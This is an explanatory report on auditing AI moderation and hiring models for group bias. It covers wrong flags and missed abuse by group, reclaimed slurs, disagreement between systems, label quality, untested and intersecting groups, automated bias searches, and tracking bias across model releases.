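| OpenAI | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christian religions, 2.35 |
| Claude with Anthropic's moderation prompt | White people, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

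A ratio can be large even when the underlying rates are small. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 3% of the film, TV and AI-related texts, so a ratio of 5.05 means it flagged about 15% of the acceptable texts about men. Claude flagged 25% of those texts, compared with 8% overall.

The high figures for men are weak evidence of bias against men, because texts about different groups differ in content. Proebsting and colleagues read a sample of the wrongly flagged summaries and similar texts and found that violence was the most common theme for most services. If the summaries tagged as being about men contain more shootings, a service that flags only violence will flag more of them.

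The evidence on non-Christian religions is stronger. For the three services that return a yes-or-no flag, the odds of a wrong flag were 3.1 to 5.4 times as high for texts about those religions, after the researchers adjusted for the other group tags, the length and source of the text, and whether it contained a slur. The adjustment can't remove every difference in content, but all the services showed the same tendency.

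One of the datasets comes close to a paired test because it puts different group names into the same phrases. OpenAI had trained its service on sentences like these. The ratio for the service's flags was 0.1 or less for seven of the nine groups, but 1.83 for straight people and 3.59 for LGBT people. Training on templates seems to have worked for most group names, but not for those describing sexual orientation.

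Services also flagged texts about different groups for different reasons. They tended to treat texts about disability as self-harm, texts about gay or straight people as sexual, and texts about non-Christian religions as hate. A single toxicity score would hide these differences, which a platform would need to know to correct the errors.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in three newer guardrails, models that check the text going into or out of a chatbot. The study tested them on sentences from the web that a filter for training data had already flagged. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The other two guardrails flagged the transgender sentences about one and a half times as often as the cisgender ones. The two sets of sentences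 also differed in content, so part of the gap may reflect sexual vocabulary or other material that the guardrails check for.

### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are hard to moderate from text alone because their meaning depends on who is speaking. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: one against Black people, one against gay men and one against women. At least five members of the targeted community had judged each post, and the majority classed about 59% of the uses as reclaimed and the rest as derogatory.

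The researchers tested four models built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general-purpose ones (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat). Neither kind was consistently better, though the researchers had expected the general-purpose models to be. Perspective API, which they included for comparison, did worse than most.

Agreement with the annotators was poor throughout. Chance and Chang measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce:

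κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. If a model labeled posts as reclaimed as often as the annotators did, they would agree on about 52% of posts by chance and about 66% at a kappa of 0.30. With 300 posts, the margin of error is about ±0.11, so the best systems did better than chance, while the worst were not detectably different from chance.

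Agreement was highest for the slur against women and lowest for the slur against Black people, for which Llama 3's kappa was only 0.04 and all the others were zero or negative. Each slur had only 100 posts, so the exact order of the models means little, but a failure shared by nearly all of them is unlikely to be due to chance.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of a slur and roughly nine in ten derogatory uses, so it treated almost any post with a slur as harmful. Its overall accuracy was 37%, while a program that called every post reclaimed would have scored about 59%. WildGuard's developers built it to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, and Chance and Chang counted its "harmful request" verdict as "derogatory". The result is a good reason not to use WildGuard to distinguish reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones, but it is a poor measure of how well WildGuard detects harmful requests.

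The annotators and the models also answered different questions. The annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not tell the models to do so. A model that labels an unknown writer's slur derogatory may be making a sensible guess, so low agreement doesn't prove that it misunderstands the community's language. The writer would still lose the post, though, and a platform that gives its model only the text provides no more information about the writer than the basic prompt did.

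#### What definitions in the prompt changed

Chance and Chang then tried a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the models to assume the writer belonged to the group. With this prompt, GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation agreed more closely with the annotators and became the only two systems to beat the 59% baseline. Gemma 2 also corrected more errors than it introduced. Llama 3 and WildChat got worse because most of their changed answers were wrong.

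The prompt added the definitions and the assumption about the writer together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The gain for Omni-Moderation is especially hard to interpret because Chance and Chang describe it as a service that returns scores, but they also report written explanations from it and say little about how they obtained them.

The definitions changed the models' explanations more consistently than their answers. Without the definitions, the explanations mentioned emoji, hashtags or affectionate wording. With them, the explanations for all three slurs repeated words from the prompt, such as "identity" and "camaraderie". The word "reclamatory" appeared only in the longer prompt, yet it became one of the most characteristic words in the explanations of *derogatory* verdicts. A moderator who read such an explanation might think the model had applied the policy carefully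 when it had mainly restated it.

ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a post violates a written policy. When the researchers added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the estimate fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses of slurs, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the slur against Black people, the two falls were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use, which penalises both missed and false identifications, rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement in the study. But much of the gain came from flagging less of everything, which, like raising the threshold for a violation, also lets more real abuse through.

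Chance and Chang conclude that LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard can't be steered at all. This is doubtful for LlamaGuard, because Stranisci and colleagues describe guardrails of its kind as judging text against a list of harms in the prompt, and a platform could edit that list.

### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed Perspective API, will shut the service down after December 31, 2026 and will not help platforms that use it move to another service, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. In 2021 the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and its users included the New York Times.

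A platform that replaces Perspective API with a service that is more capable on average could still end up wrongly flagging some groups more often. In their audit, Proebsting and colleagues found that Perspective API had the smallest worst-case ratio on film, TV and AI-related texts and one of the smallest on comments, which they credit to Jigsaw's long work on the problem. It was weak on reclaimed slurs and implied hate, but so were most of its possible successors.

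Researchers will also lose a measurement tool when Perspective API closes. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counted 241 research papers that used or criticised the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 50 used it to study online discussion. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat those measurements on new text. If researchers continue a trend line with another service, an apparent change in speech may be due to the switch.

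### Abuse that models miss when the target is a woman

The evidence on missed abuse comes from a paired test, which is a cleaner design. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, built the test from HateCheck, a set of short test sentences published in 2021. They took 421 templates and filled the target slot in each with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. HateCheck labels 325 of the templates hateful and 96 acceptable, whichever group fills the slot.

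A September 2026 test covered four models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Each had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the full HateCheck set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of acceptable ones left alone. By the usual standard, all four would count as reliable classifiers.

To find differences between groups, Wang and Song calculated an excess error. For each template, they took the model's error on one group (1 if wrong, 0 if right) and subtracted its average error on the other six, then averaged the results over all the templates. A hateful template that the model misses only for women adds 1 to the women's total, while one that it misses for all seven groups adds nothing, because the sentence itself is hard to classify.

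| Model | Excess misses for women (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.5 |

Hy4 missed 32 of the hateful sentences about women (about 10%), compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other groups. This gap barely shows in overall accuracy because women are one group of seven and most sentences are easy. An audit without test sentences about women would have missed the largest gap. Hy4's miss rate was also 2.9 points higher for abuse of immigrants than for abuse of the other groups.

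#### Group hatred recast as personal dislike

The models gave a reason with each verdict, so Wang and Song could compare a model's reasons for two versions of one sentence. Hy4 labeled "I have so much disdain for these trans people" as hate speech that targeted a protected characteristic. When "women" replaced "trans people", it described the sentence as "strong personal dislike" and did not flag it.

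A text search for such phrases found the contrast in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women but caught for at least one other group, and in 9 of 16 such templates for DeepSeek. These reasons show which standard a model claimed to apply but, as in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan test, not necessarily what caused its decision.

Some of the models' classifications are defensible, because HateCheck's definition covers only abuse that targets people for belonging to a group, and a threat to kill "that woman" may have nothing to do with her sex. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. But this doesn't justify the whole gap, since Hy4 also passed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general, and flagged the same sentence about every other group.

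Wang and Song tested whether the models lacked a clear rule by adding HateCheck's definition, which names sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. The definition clearly failed to close the gap. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a real improvement of up to about four points. The models gave the same kind of reason as before for most of the remaining misses. DeepSeek, for example, still explained that a threat to murder "that woman" did not target her as a member of a protected group.

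The definition worsened Hy4's results for immigrants, raising its excess for them from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 passed 13 sentences that it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants were not named. Anyone who writes a moderation policy for a model should therefore check which groups the list leaves out, because the model may allow abuse aimed at them.

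The gap for women dates back to at least 2021, when HateCheck found that classifiers missed abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other groups. Chance and Chang's results hint at the same weakness, since Omni-Moderation gave many derogatory uses of the slur against women a hate score near zero. But the four models that Wang and Song tested all come from Chinese developers, and short template sentences lack the context of real posts. The size of the gap on real platforms, or in models from American companies, is unknown.

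#### Wrong flags and the make-up of the test

Most of the group differences in wrong flags shrank or disappeared when Wang and Song compared sentences built from the same templates. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the acceptable sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. The excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 7.8) within identical templates. Eight of GLM's 13 wrong flags in sentences about Black people were for reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of the groups.

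The raw comparison had therefore mixed how the model treats a group's name with how many hard sentences the test contains about that group. The same problem may affect Proebsting and colleagues' ratios, which mostly compare different texts. Flagging reclaimed slurs still harms the people who use them, but making the model less sensitive to the word "Black" would not address the cause.

MiniMax made a different kind of error, wrongly flagging 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it. It did so about equally for every group, but in practice this error would probably most affect people who often have reason to respond to abuse.

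### One sentence, seven verdicts

A user's protection also depends on which moderation system the platform uses. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built more than 1.3 million sentences, each combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, and a hateful, neutral or positive phrase. Many hateful sentences also included a call to exclude or harm the group. They tested the same sentences on seven systems: OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3 and Perspective API.

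For the hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.514 with Perspective API to 0.943 with Mistral's moderation service. The systems agreed most on abuse based on sexual orientation, gender and race, and less on abuse based on education, class or shared interests. This is partly expected, since hate-speech rules generally protect the first three categories and contain little about the others. But the systems also differed on identical abuse of Christians, with average scores from 0.588 to 0.970, even though the rules usually protect religion.

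These score gaps exaggerate the disagreement over what to remove, because the same score can mean different things in different systems. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that OpenAI's service flags text at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63. For abuse of "woke people", OpenAI's average score was 0.417 and Mistral's was 0.943, but each average was above that service's threshold. The general-purpose models had no single threshold. For example, the score at which Claude began to call a sentence hate speech varied from group to group.

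The systems disagreed most about sentences that paired a slur with praise, such as a statement that uses a slur for a group and says everyone in it is a great person. For a slur against Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those of OpenAI's service ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. No plausible threshold would make them agree. Claude gave more weight to the slur and OpenAI's service gave more to the praise, so they would also treat reclaimed slurs differently.

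Mistral's service gave positive sentences about white nationalists a hate-speech score above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.02. Whether such praise counts as hateful is a policy choice, and a platform that buys a moderation service adopts that service's choice, often without knowing it. Users can't easily find out what the choice is either. Facebook, Instagram and X do not make clear which models they use, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

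### Who decides which label is right

An error rate needs a correct answer, and these studies get theirs from different people.

| Study | Whose judgement counts as correct |
|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues | The annotators of four existing datasets |
| Proebsting and colleagues | Earlier annotators, and the age ratings of films and TV programmes |
| Chance and Chang | A majority of annotators from the targeted community, supposing that the writer belongs to it |
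| Wang and Song | HateCheck's labels, identical for all seven groups |
| Stranisci and colleagues | Two linguistics students, for a sample of 500 sentences |
| Fasching and Lelkes | Nobody, since they compare the systems with one another |

Some of the disagreement is about values, and some is about facts missing from the text, such as who wrote it. Stranisci and colleagues asked their two students whether they would remove a sentence, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. This figure would probably differ for a random sample, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students disagreed with each other about 15% of the time.

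Whether a flag is wrong also depends on the platform's rules. Wang and Song found 26 HateCheck sentences that all four models got wrong, where chance would have produced about three. In 24 of them, the target was an individual or an unprotected group, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels these sentences non-hateful because they don't attack a protected group, but a platform that bans all personal abuse would be correct to flag them.

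Proebsting and colleagues count a summary as acceptable if the film is rated suitable for 13-year-olds. That standard is reasonable for a storytelling tool, but a platform for young children could fairly set a stricter one. Even a vote within the community has limits, because members of a group can use a slur to insult one another, and a majority vote discards the view of those who heard an insult when most heard a joke.

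Faulty labels can also make a system look biased when it isn't. Suppose a system wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 acceptable posts about each of two groups, a false-positive rate of 5%. Annotators then mislabel 50 abusive posts about group B as acceptable. The system correctly flags 40 of these, but each is counted as a false positive. Group B's measured false-positive rate rises to 90/1,050, or 8.6%, and the system appears biased against posts about group B because of the annotators' mistakes.

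Hartmann and colleagues found mistakes of this kind when they reread the services' errors. They judged that 2% to 13% of the supposedly wrong flags were on hateful content, and that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were not hateful. They were unsure about another 9% to 18%. An audit that compares groups should therefore have people reread a sample of the errors for each group separately, because mistakes in the labels alone could produce a gap of a few percentage points.

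## What a test set cannot show about groups it leaves out

Wang and Song found that Hy4 missed more hateful sentences about women than about other groups. They could detect this only because their test set included sentences about women. Without those sentences, Hy4's measured miss rate on the shared templates would have been 1.5% instead of 2.7%, even though the model would have been the same.

### From a score to a claim about a group

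The general argument has three steps:

1. A score estimates how a model behaves on inputs like those in the eval set.
2. If the set contains nothing by or about a group, any error rate for that group, from 0% to 100%, fits the score.
3. A claim about that group therefore rests on a further assumption, that the model treats the untested group much as it treats the tested ones.

The assumption may be true, but whoever makes it needs evidence from somewhere other than the score.

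Suppose a moderation model makes errors on 4% of the posts in its test set, and a group missing from the set writes 5% of the posts on the platform. The tested groups contribute 0.95 × 4% = 3.8 percentage points to the overall error rate. The missing group adds nothing if the model is always right about its posts, and 5 points if it is always wrong. The true overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 3.8% to 8.8%.

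An error rate of 100% is unrealistic, but a platform could easily overlook a lower one. If the model erred on 24% of the missing group's posts, six times the rate for everyone else, the overall rate would be 5%, one point above the test score. A platform that watched only the overall rate might attribute the increase to harder posts.

### Why a handful of examples is not enough

Adding 20 sentences about an omitted group to a test set does little to show how well the model handles that group. If the model gets all 20 right, its true error rate for the group could still be about 14%, the rate p at which it would get 20 right in a row only 5% of the time, from (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 4% would take 74 correct answers in a row, and showing that it is below 1% would take 299.

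A small group has little effect on the overall error rate, even when the model does much worse on it. Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, 20 of which concern one group. If the model gets 4 of those 20 wrong (20%) and errs on 5% of the other 980, its overall error rate is 5.3%. The margin of error on that figure is about 1.4 points, so the extra 0.3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

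A disaggregated result, which gives a separate score for each group, would at least reveal the 20% error rate. But 4 errors in 20 items are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 44%. A test set that mirrors real traffic therefore gives its least precise results for the smallest groups. A better design includes roughly the same number of items for every group and weights the groups by their share of traffic when calculating the overall score.

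### Removing one group from a real test

DeepSeek's only clear gap in missed abuse was 4.4 points, for women. Wang and Song would not have found it if they had tested only the other six groups.

Leaving women out would also have changed the result for immigrants, because DeepSeek's errors on sentences about women raise the average that Wang and Song compare immigrants against. Without those sentences, the excess for immigrants over the average would rise from 0.8 points to about 1.6. A missing group can therefore distort comparisons among the groups that remain, though the published figures don't show whether the larger excess would be statistically clear.

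HateCheck's definition of hate speech covers age, pregnancy and family status, but none of the seven groups it tests is based on these characteristics, and Muslims are the only religious group. Balanced accuracy above 0.95 on HateCheck is therefore no evidence of how well a model detects abuse aimed at old people, pregnant women or Jews.

### Does bias on one trait predict bias on another?

A developer could argue that the missing groups don't need their own tests because one training process shapes all of a model's decisions, so a model that treats people evenly across race and gender will probably do the same across age and caste.

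Across hiring, loans and university admissions, Arcuschin and colleagues found 22 gender biases in six models, all favouring women, and 21 biases on race, ethnicity or religion, all favouring minorities. Several of these are rewordings of the same bias, so the counts overstate the number of distinct biases.

The size of a bias is much harder to predict. In Gao and colleagues' table, the race and gender gaps have a correlation of 0.31, so one gap accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. An auditor who tested Claude 3 Haiku only for race would have missed the largest gender gap in the table, and testing Llama-3.1-8B only for gender would have missed the largest race gap.

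The direction of a bias may also differ for groups the test set leaves out. Most recent models slightly favour women and Black applicants when only the name changes, but Kamruzzaman and Kim found a preference for candidates who reported no disability, even for jobs such as cashier and software developer, in which the employment rates of disabled and non-disabled people differ little. The studies used different models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they are a good reason not to extrapolate from tested groups to untested ones.

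Training a model to reduce one bias can make others worse. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) trained models to remove gender bias and then measured bias on other traits. Overall results improved, but in ambiguous contexts, bias on physical appearance became significantly worse in every model, and bias on sexual orientation and disability also worsened. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports both good and bad side effects, with the largest of each on religion. These results count against the idea that one underlying tendency produces all of a model's biases, because reducing one should then reduce the rest. They don't show how often biases diverge in an unmodified model, because retraining disturbs a model in ways that ordinary use doesn't.

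An error more plausibly extends to untested groups when it comes from a feature of the text unrelated to the group. MiniMax wrongly flagged quotations of hate speech about equally often for all seven groups in Wang and Song's test, and it would probably do the same for an eighth. But DeepSeek's good results on abuse of six groups did not predict its result for women. Testers can use known biases to help choose which groups to test next, but not as a substitute for testing them.

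### Combinations of traits

An eval set can include every group and still hide what happens where groups overlap. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population divided evenly by race and gender, and a system that accepts only Black men and White women. The system accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no Black women or White men.

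| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a system rejected every Black woman and every White man but accepted every Black man and every White woman, separate audits by race and gender would find no difference, provided the four groups were the same size. The résumé scores reported by An and colleagues show a mild version of this pattern. GPT-3.5 scored Black women higher and Black men lower, by amounts that nearly cancelled out.

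A test set could cover every combination of traits, but each added trait multiplies the number of groups. Nghiem and colleagues used 320 first names, 40 for each of their eight combinations of race and gender. Adding two age bands and the presence or absence of a disability would make 32 groups. Keita and colleagues planned 1,490,400 requests for their twelve combinations, and one more yes-or-no trait would have doubled that number. The number of pairwise comparisons grows even faster, from 28 for 8 groups to 496 for 32, so the correction for multiple comparisons becomes much stricter.

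Researchers who invent résumés can add more for a small group if they have the money, but an employer's own records may contain too few people from that group to test. If 10% of 2,000 applicants are disabled, 5% are Native American and the two traits are independent, only 10 applicants are both.

Combining traits can change an audit's result. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), DeepSeek R1's lowest selection-rate ratio by race was 0.809, just above the four-fifths threshold. When the researchers combined race and gender, every language model tested fell below the threshold, while Match Score, a commercial hiring product, stayed at 0.906 or above. The comparison favors that product, so independent replication would be valuable.

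Such ratios also drop partly by chance as more groups are compared. Suppose a system gives every applicant a 30% chance of selection, whatever their group, and each group has 400 applicants. With two groups, the lower selection rate will be about 0.92 of the higher one on average. With eight groups, the lowest rate will be about 0.80 of the highest on average, which is right at the threshold. An auditor who reports the lowest ratio should compare it with what chance would produce for that number and size of groups.

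Results for one combination of race and gender can also vary from résumé to résumé. Webster compared ratings of résumés with names from six race-gender groups to ratings of the same résumés without names, and found that adding a name did not consistently raise or lower the rating. Gemini rated an underqualified candidate lower with names from all six groups, which looks more like an effect of having a name at all than of race or gender. Claude rated a highly qualified finance candidate higher with names from five of the six groups, but only the effect for Hispanic women remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

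#### Searching the combinations automatically

Kearns and colleagues propose a standard that covers all combinations of recorded traits at once. For every group g, it requires

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ

where α is the group's share of the population, β is the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and γ is a limit that the auditor chooses. On their count, the number of groups doubles with every added trait. Facebook's hate-speech policy protected at least eight traits in 2017, which makes 2⁸ = 256 groups.

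A program can check the standard without listing every group by looking for a simple rule that predicts the system's decisions from people's protected traits. If the rule "Black, female and over 50" predicts rejection better than chance, it describes a group that the system disadvantages. Kearns and colleagues prove that the check is as hard as learning such a rule. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can succeed in every case, but ordinary learning methods often work on real data. Their experiment used simple regression to search groups defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime.

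The standard allows larger gaps for smaller groups because it multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. With a limit of 0.005, a group that makes up half the population may differ from the overall rate by one percentage point, while a group that makes up 1% may differ by 50 points. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that this lets an auditor ignore very small groups, and consider it necessary because there is too little data on such groups. New York City's audit rules contain a similar exclusion, but a shortage of data is a poor reason to assume that members of small groups are treated fairly.

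The search also covers only recorded traits. If an employer never asked about disability, the program cannot find a rule that includes it.

### Groups that tests seldom include

Most name tests of language models compare White, Black, Hispanic and sometimes Asian applicants, but people discriminate on many other grounds. Keita and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nearly all the correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020. It found that discrimination against disabled, older and less attractive applicants was at least as severe as ethnic discrimination.

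Disability bias in AI hiring "remains underexamined", according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026). The study that combines disability with the most other traits is Phutane and colleagues' test of six models. They asked each model to write a conversation between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. The prompt stated outright that the candidate was blind, was autistic or had cerebral palsy, and some versions added that the candidate was a man, a woman or transgender. Some of the Indian candidates were Brahmins, a traditionally high-status caste, and others were Dalits, whom the caste system historically confined to stigmatised work. A model then checked each conversation for eight harms, such as doubting the candidate's competence or valuing the candidate mainly as a symbol of diversity.

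At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those about a candidate with no stated identity. The five harms specific to disability were already so common that adding a second trait could hardly increase them. The other three harms rose by 10% to 51% when the disabled candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste, but by only 6% for men and Brahmins. None of the standard moderation tools the researchers tried flagged any of these conversations, so a company relying on such a tool to check a hiring assistant's output would have missed the harms.

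The definitions of harm are broad enough to include the remark that a disabled employee can be as productive as anyone else with the right tools, which many readers would find unobjectionable. The design also includes no Dalit woman without a disability, so it can't show how much of the increase comes from caste and gender alone and how much from their combination with disability.

Evidence on caste without disability is mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, using names that included Indian surnames associated with constitutionally protected castes, and found little or no bias. It also describes a 2025 study by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often. *Invisible Filters* (2025) varied the names on Indian interview transcripts by gender, region and caste and, according to Roy and colleagues,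 found no significant effect. The results may differ partly because the studies used different measures, since a model can associate a caste with certain occupations without changing its decision about a particular applicant. The two null results are encouraging, but a few studies of surnames can't rule out bias from other signals of caste, such as villages, colleges or scholarships.

*BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models how far they agreed that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers, and how far they agreed with the reverse. Nine leaned towards older workers. All ten clearly rejected the claim in favour of the young, but their support for the opposite claim was weaker. Agreeing with a general statement is very different from choosing between two résumés, so this is weak evidence about how a screener would treat a 60-year-old. The study also didn't separate older men from older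 women. It cites earlier work in which ChatGPT rated older men as more qualified while presenting women as younger and less experienced, so an average preference for older workers could hide a benefit that goes mostly to men.

Keita and colleagues are among the few to include Arab and Native American applicants, and their results show why adding a group to the test isn't always enough. Their models identified the Native American versions only 48% of the time. If a model advanced applicants it recognised as Native American 4 percentage points less often and treated the rest like everyone else, the measured gap would be only 1.9 points. Detecting it would take about four times as many pairs as detecting the full 4-point gap. If the model recognised none of them, the test would find no gap, however strong the bias. A null result is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment for a group that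 the model rarely recognises. Even this test left out Pacific Islander applicants and anyone with pronouns other than "she" or "he".

### Searching for biases that nobody listed

All of these tests begin with a list of groups. Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated search that begins with the applications instead. It works as follows:

1. A program sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and picks three from each.
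2. A language model, OpenAI's o3, reads these 30 applications and proposes attributes that might sway a biased human. It doesn't see the tested model's decisions.
3. A second model writes two versions of each application, one with more of the attribute and one with less. A third discards attributes whose versions also differ in other ways.
4. The tested model decides on both versions and explains its reasoning. The search drops any attribute that more than 30% of the explanations cite as a reason, because it looks for biases that models don't mention.
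5. McNemar's test compares the discordant pairs, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes. The search starts with about 200 applications and adds more in stages, giving up early on attributes that are unlikely to reach significance.

For the hiring task, o3 proposed 260 attributes. The search discarded 3 as duplicates and 167 because of flawed versions, which left 90 to test on up to 1,336 résumés. Five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks had already found both biases by hand in the same résumés, but QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish speakers was new.

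The loan task is the best argument for this kind of search because it revealed two preferences that a test changing only names would have missed. Three models approved applications in flawless English more often than the same applications with grammatical errors, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. Two of them also preferred a formal tone to a casual one, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Both preferences probably do the most harm to people who learned English late or had little schooling.

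To check the method, the researchers instructed one model to apply 40 secret biases. The search found 34 and identified the direction of each correctly. It missed the other six because the filter wrongly flagged the model as having given the attribute as a reason. A third of the 52 biases that the search reported in ordinary models have 95% intervals that include zero, probably because the formula for the intervals treats the two versions of an application as unrelated, while McNemar's test uses the pairing. Even so, intervals that include zero make the smaller effects less certain.

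The search filters out attributes that a model mentions in its responses, which suits the researchers' purpose better than an employer's. In a follow-up test, proficiency in English raised one model's rate of interview recommendations by 21.5 points, far more than any bias in the main hiring results. The search excluded it because the model cited English in 79% of its responses. In the admissions task, the first filter removed between 78% and 87% of the attributes before the search measured their effects. Rejection for a bad reason harms an applicant even if the model states the reason, so an employer who uses this method should also test the filtered attributes.

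#### Why the search still depends on its inputs

o3 must list sentences from the applications as evidence for the attributes it proposes. If none of the 30 applications mentions a disability, o3 is unlikely to propose disability as an attribute. In a random sample of 30, a trait that appears in 2% of applications would be absent 55% of the time. Sampling from clusters changes this figure, and helps if the applications with the trait form their own cluster. Clustering can't help if no application in the dataset contains the trait.

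Arcuschin and colleagues also instruct o3 to consider implied traits and protected attributes, so it may propose some that the applications barely hint at. Still, they acknowledge that the search can't test a bias o3 doesn't propose. The other inputs also limit what the search can show. The hiring task used a single job description, for a software engineer, so its results may not hold for hiring nurses. When the researchers adapted the method to an earlier study of GPT-3.5-turbo in three languages, they found six significant biases in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian.

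A single run can also miss a bias that other runs find. In five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, the search found a gender bias every time but found a bias concerning minority ethnicity only twice.

People can add their own attributes to the list, and the original data need not contain them because the search writes them into existing applications. Arcuschin and colleagues did this to compare fluency in four languages. In a first screening of 200 pairs, Mandarin raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate by 5.5 points, Spanish by 5.0, and French and German by 1.0 each. None of these effects was statistically significant after the full correction for multiple comparisons, but those for Mandarin and Spanish would be worth testing on a larger sample. An employer could ask disability organisations or its own applicants which details people hesitate to put on a résumé, and add those to the list.

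## Tracking bias measures beside quality measures

A company that has chosen which groups and cues to test has to keep testing, because developers often replace their models. By Gao and colleagues' figures, an employer that followed OpenAI's releases from 2023 to 2026 would have had a screener whose racial preference reversed and then nearly disappeared. Tests of how well the models write or reason would not have shown these changes.

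### A better score and a worse result for one group

Suppose a company uses one language model to moderate posts on its platform and to screen its job applicants, and the developer offers a new version. The company tests both versions on the same 10,000 posts, of which group A wrote 9,000 and group B wrote 1,000. In each group, 10% of the posts break the rules. The company also tests both versions on 5,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. All the figures are invented.

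| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all posts | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| False-positive rate, group A | 5% | 3% |
| False-positive rate, group B | 6% | 10% |
| False-negative rate, group A | 20% | 15% |
| False-negative rate, group B | 22% | 20% |
| Callback gap in favour of group A (points) | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Version 2 makes 488 errors, down from 661, so its accuracy is higher. Errors on group A's posts fall by 207, but errors on group B's posts rise by 34. The number of acceptable group B posts that the model flags rises from 54 to 90, and only 80 of version 2's 170 flags on group B's posts are correct. The additional errors on group B's posts have little effect on overall accuracy because group B writes only a tenth of the posts.

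If the company keeps version 1, it leaves up 45 abusive posts by group A that version 2 would have caught. If it switches, it removes more acceptable posts by group B, and group B's applicants do worse with the same résumés. Using a different version for each group would require identifying each person's group and deliberately treating the groups differently. The company could also raise version 2's threshold, which would reduce wrong flags but miss some of the extra abuse version 2 now catches, or keep version 1 until the developer finds the cause.

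The company can't decide from accuracy alone how much worse one group may fare in exchange for fewer errors overall. It should set that limit before it sees the results, because afterwards the people who want to launch the new version will have a strong incentive to find the gap tolerable.

### The routine at each release

1. Keep a fixed paired set, with the same base texts, cues, prompt and answer format, so that a change in the result comes from the model.
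2. Report each measure separately for each group, next to accuracy.
3. Set a tolerance for each gap in advance. A tolerance of zero is unworkable, because no finite test can show that a gap is exactly zero.
4. Calculate an interval around each gap and compare the whole interval with the tolerance. The version passes if the interval lies inside the tolerance and fails if it lies outside. If the interval straddles the limit, the test has not settled the matter.
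5. Rerun the test whenever the model, prompt or threshold changes.
6. Monitor selection and flag rates in real use.

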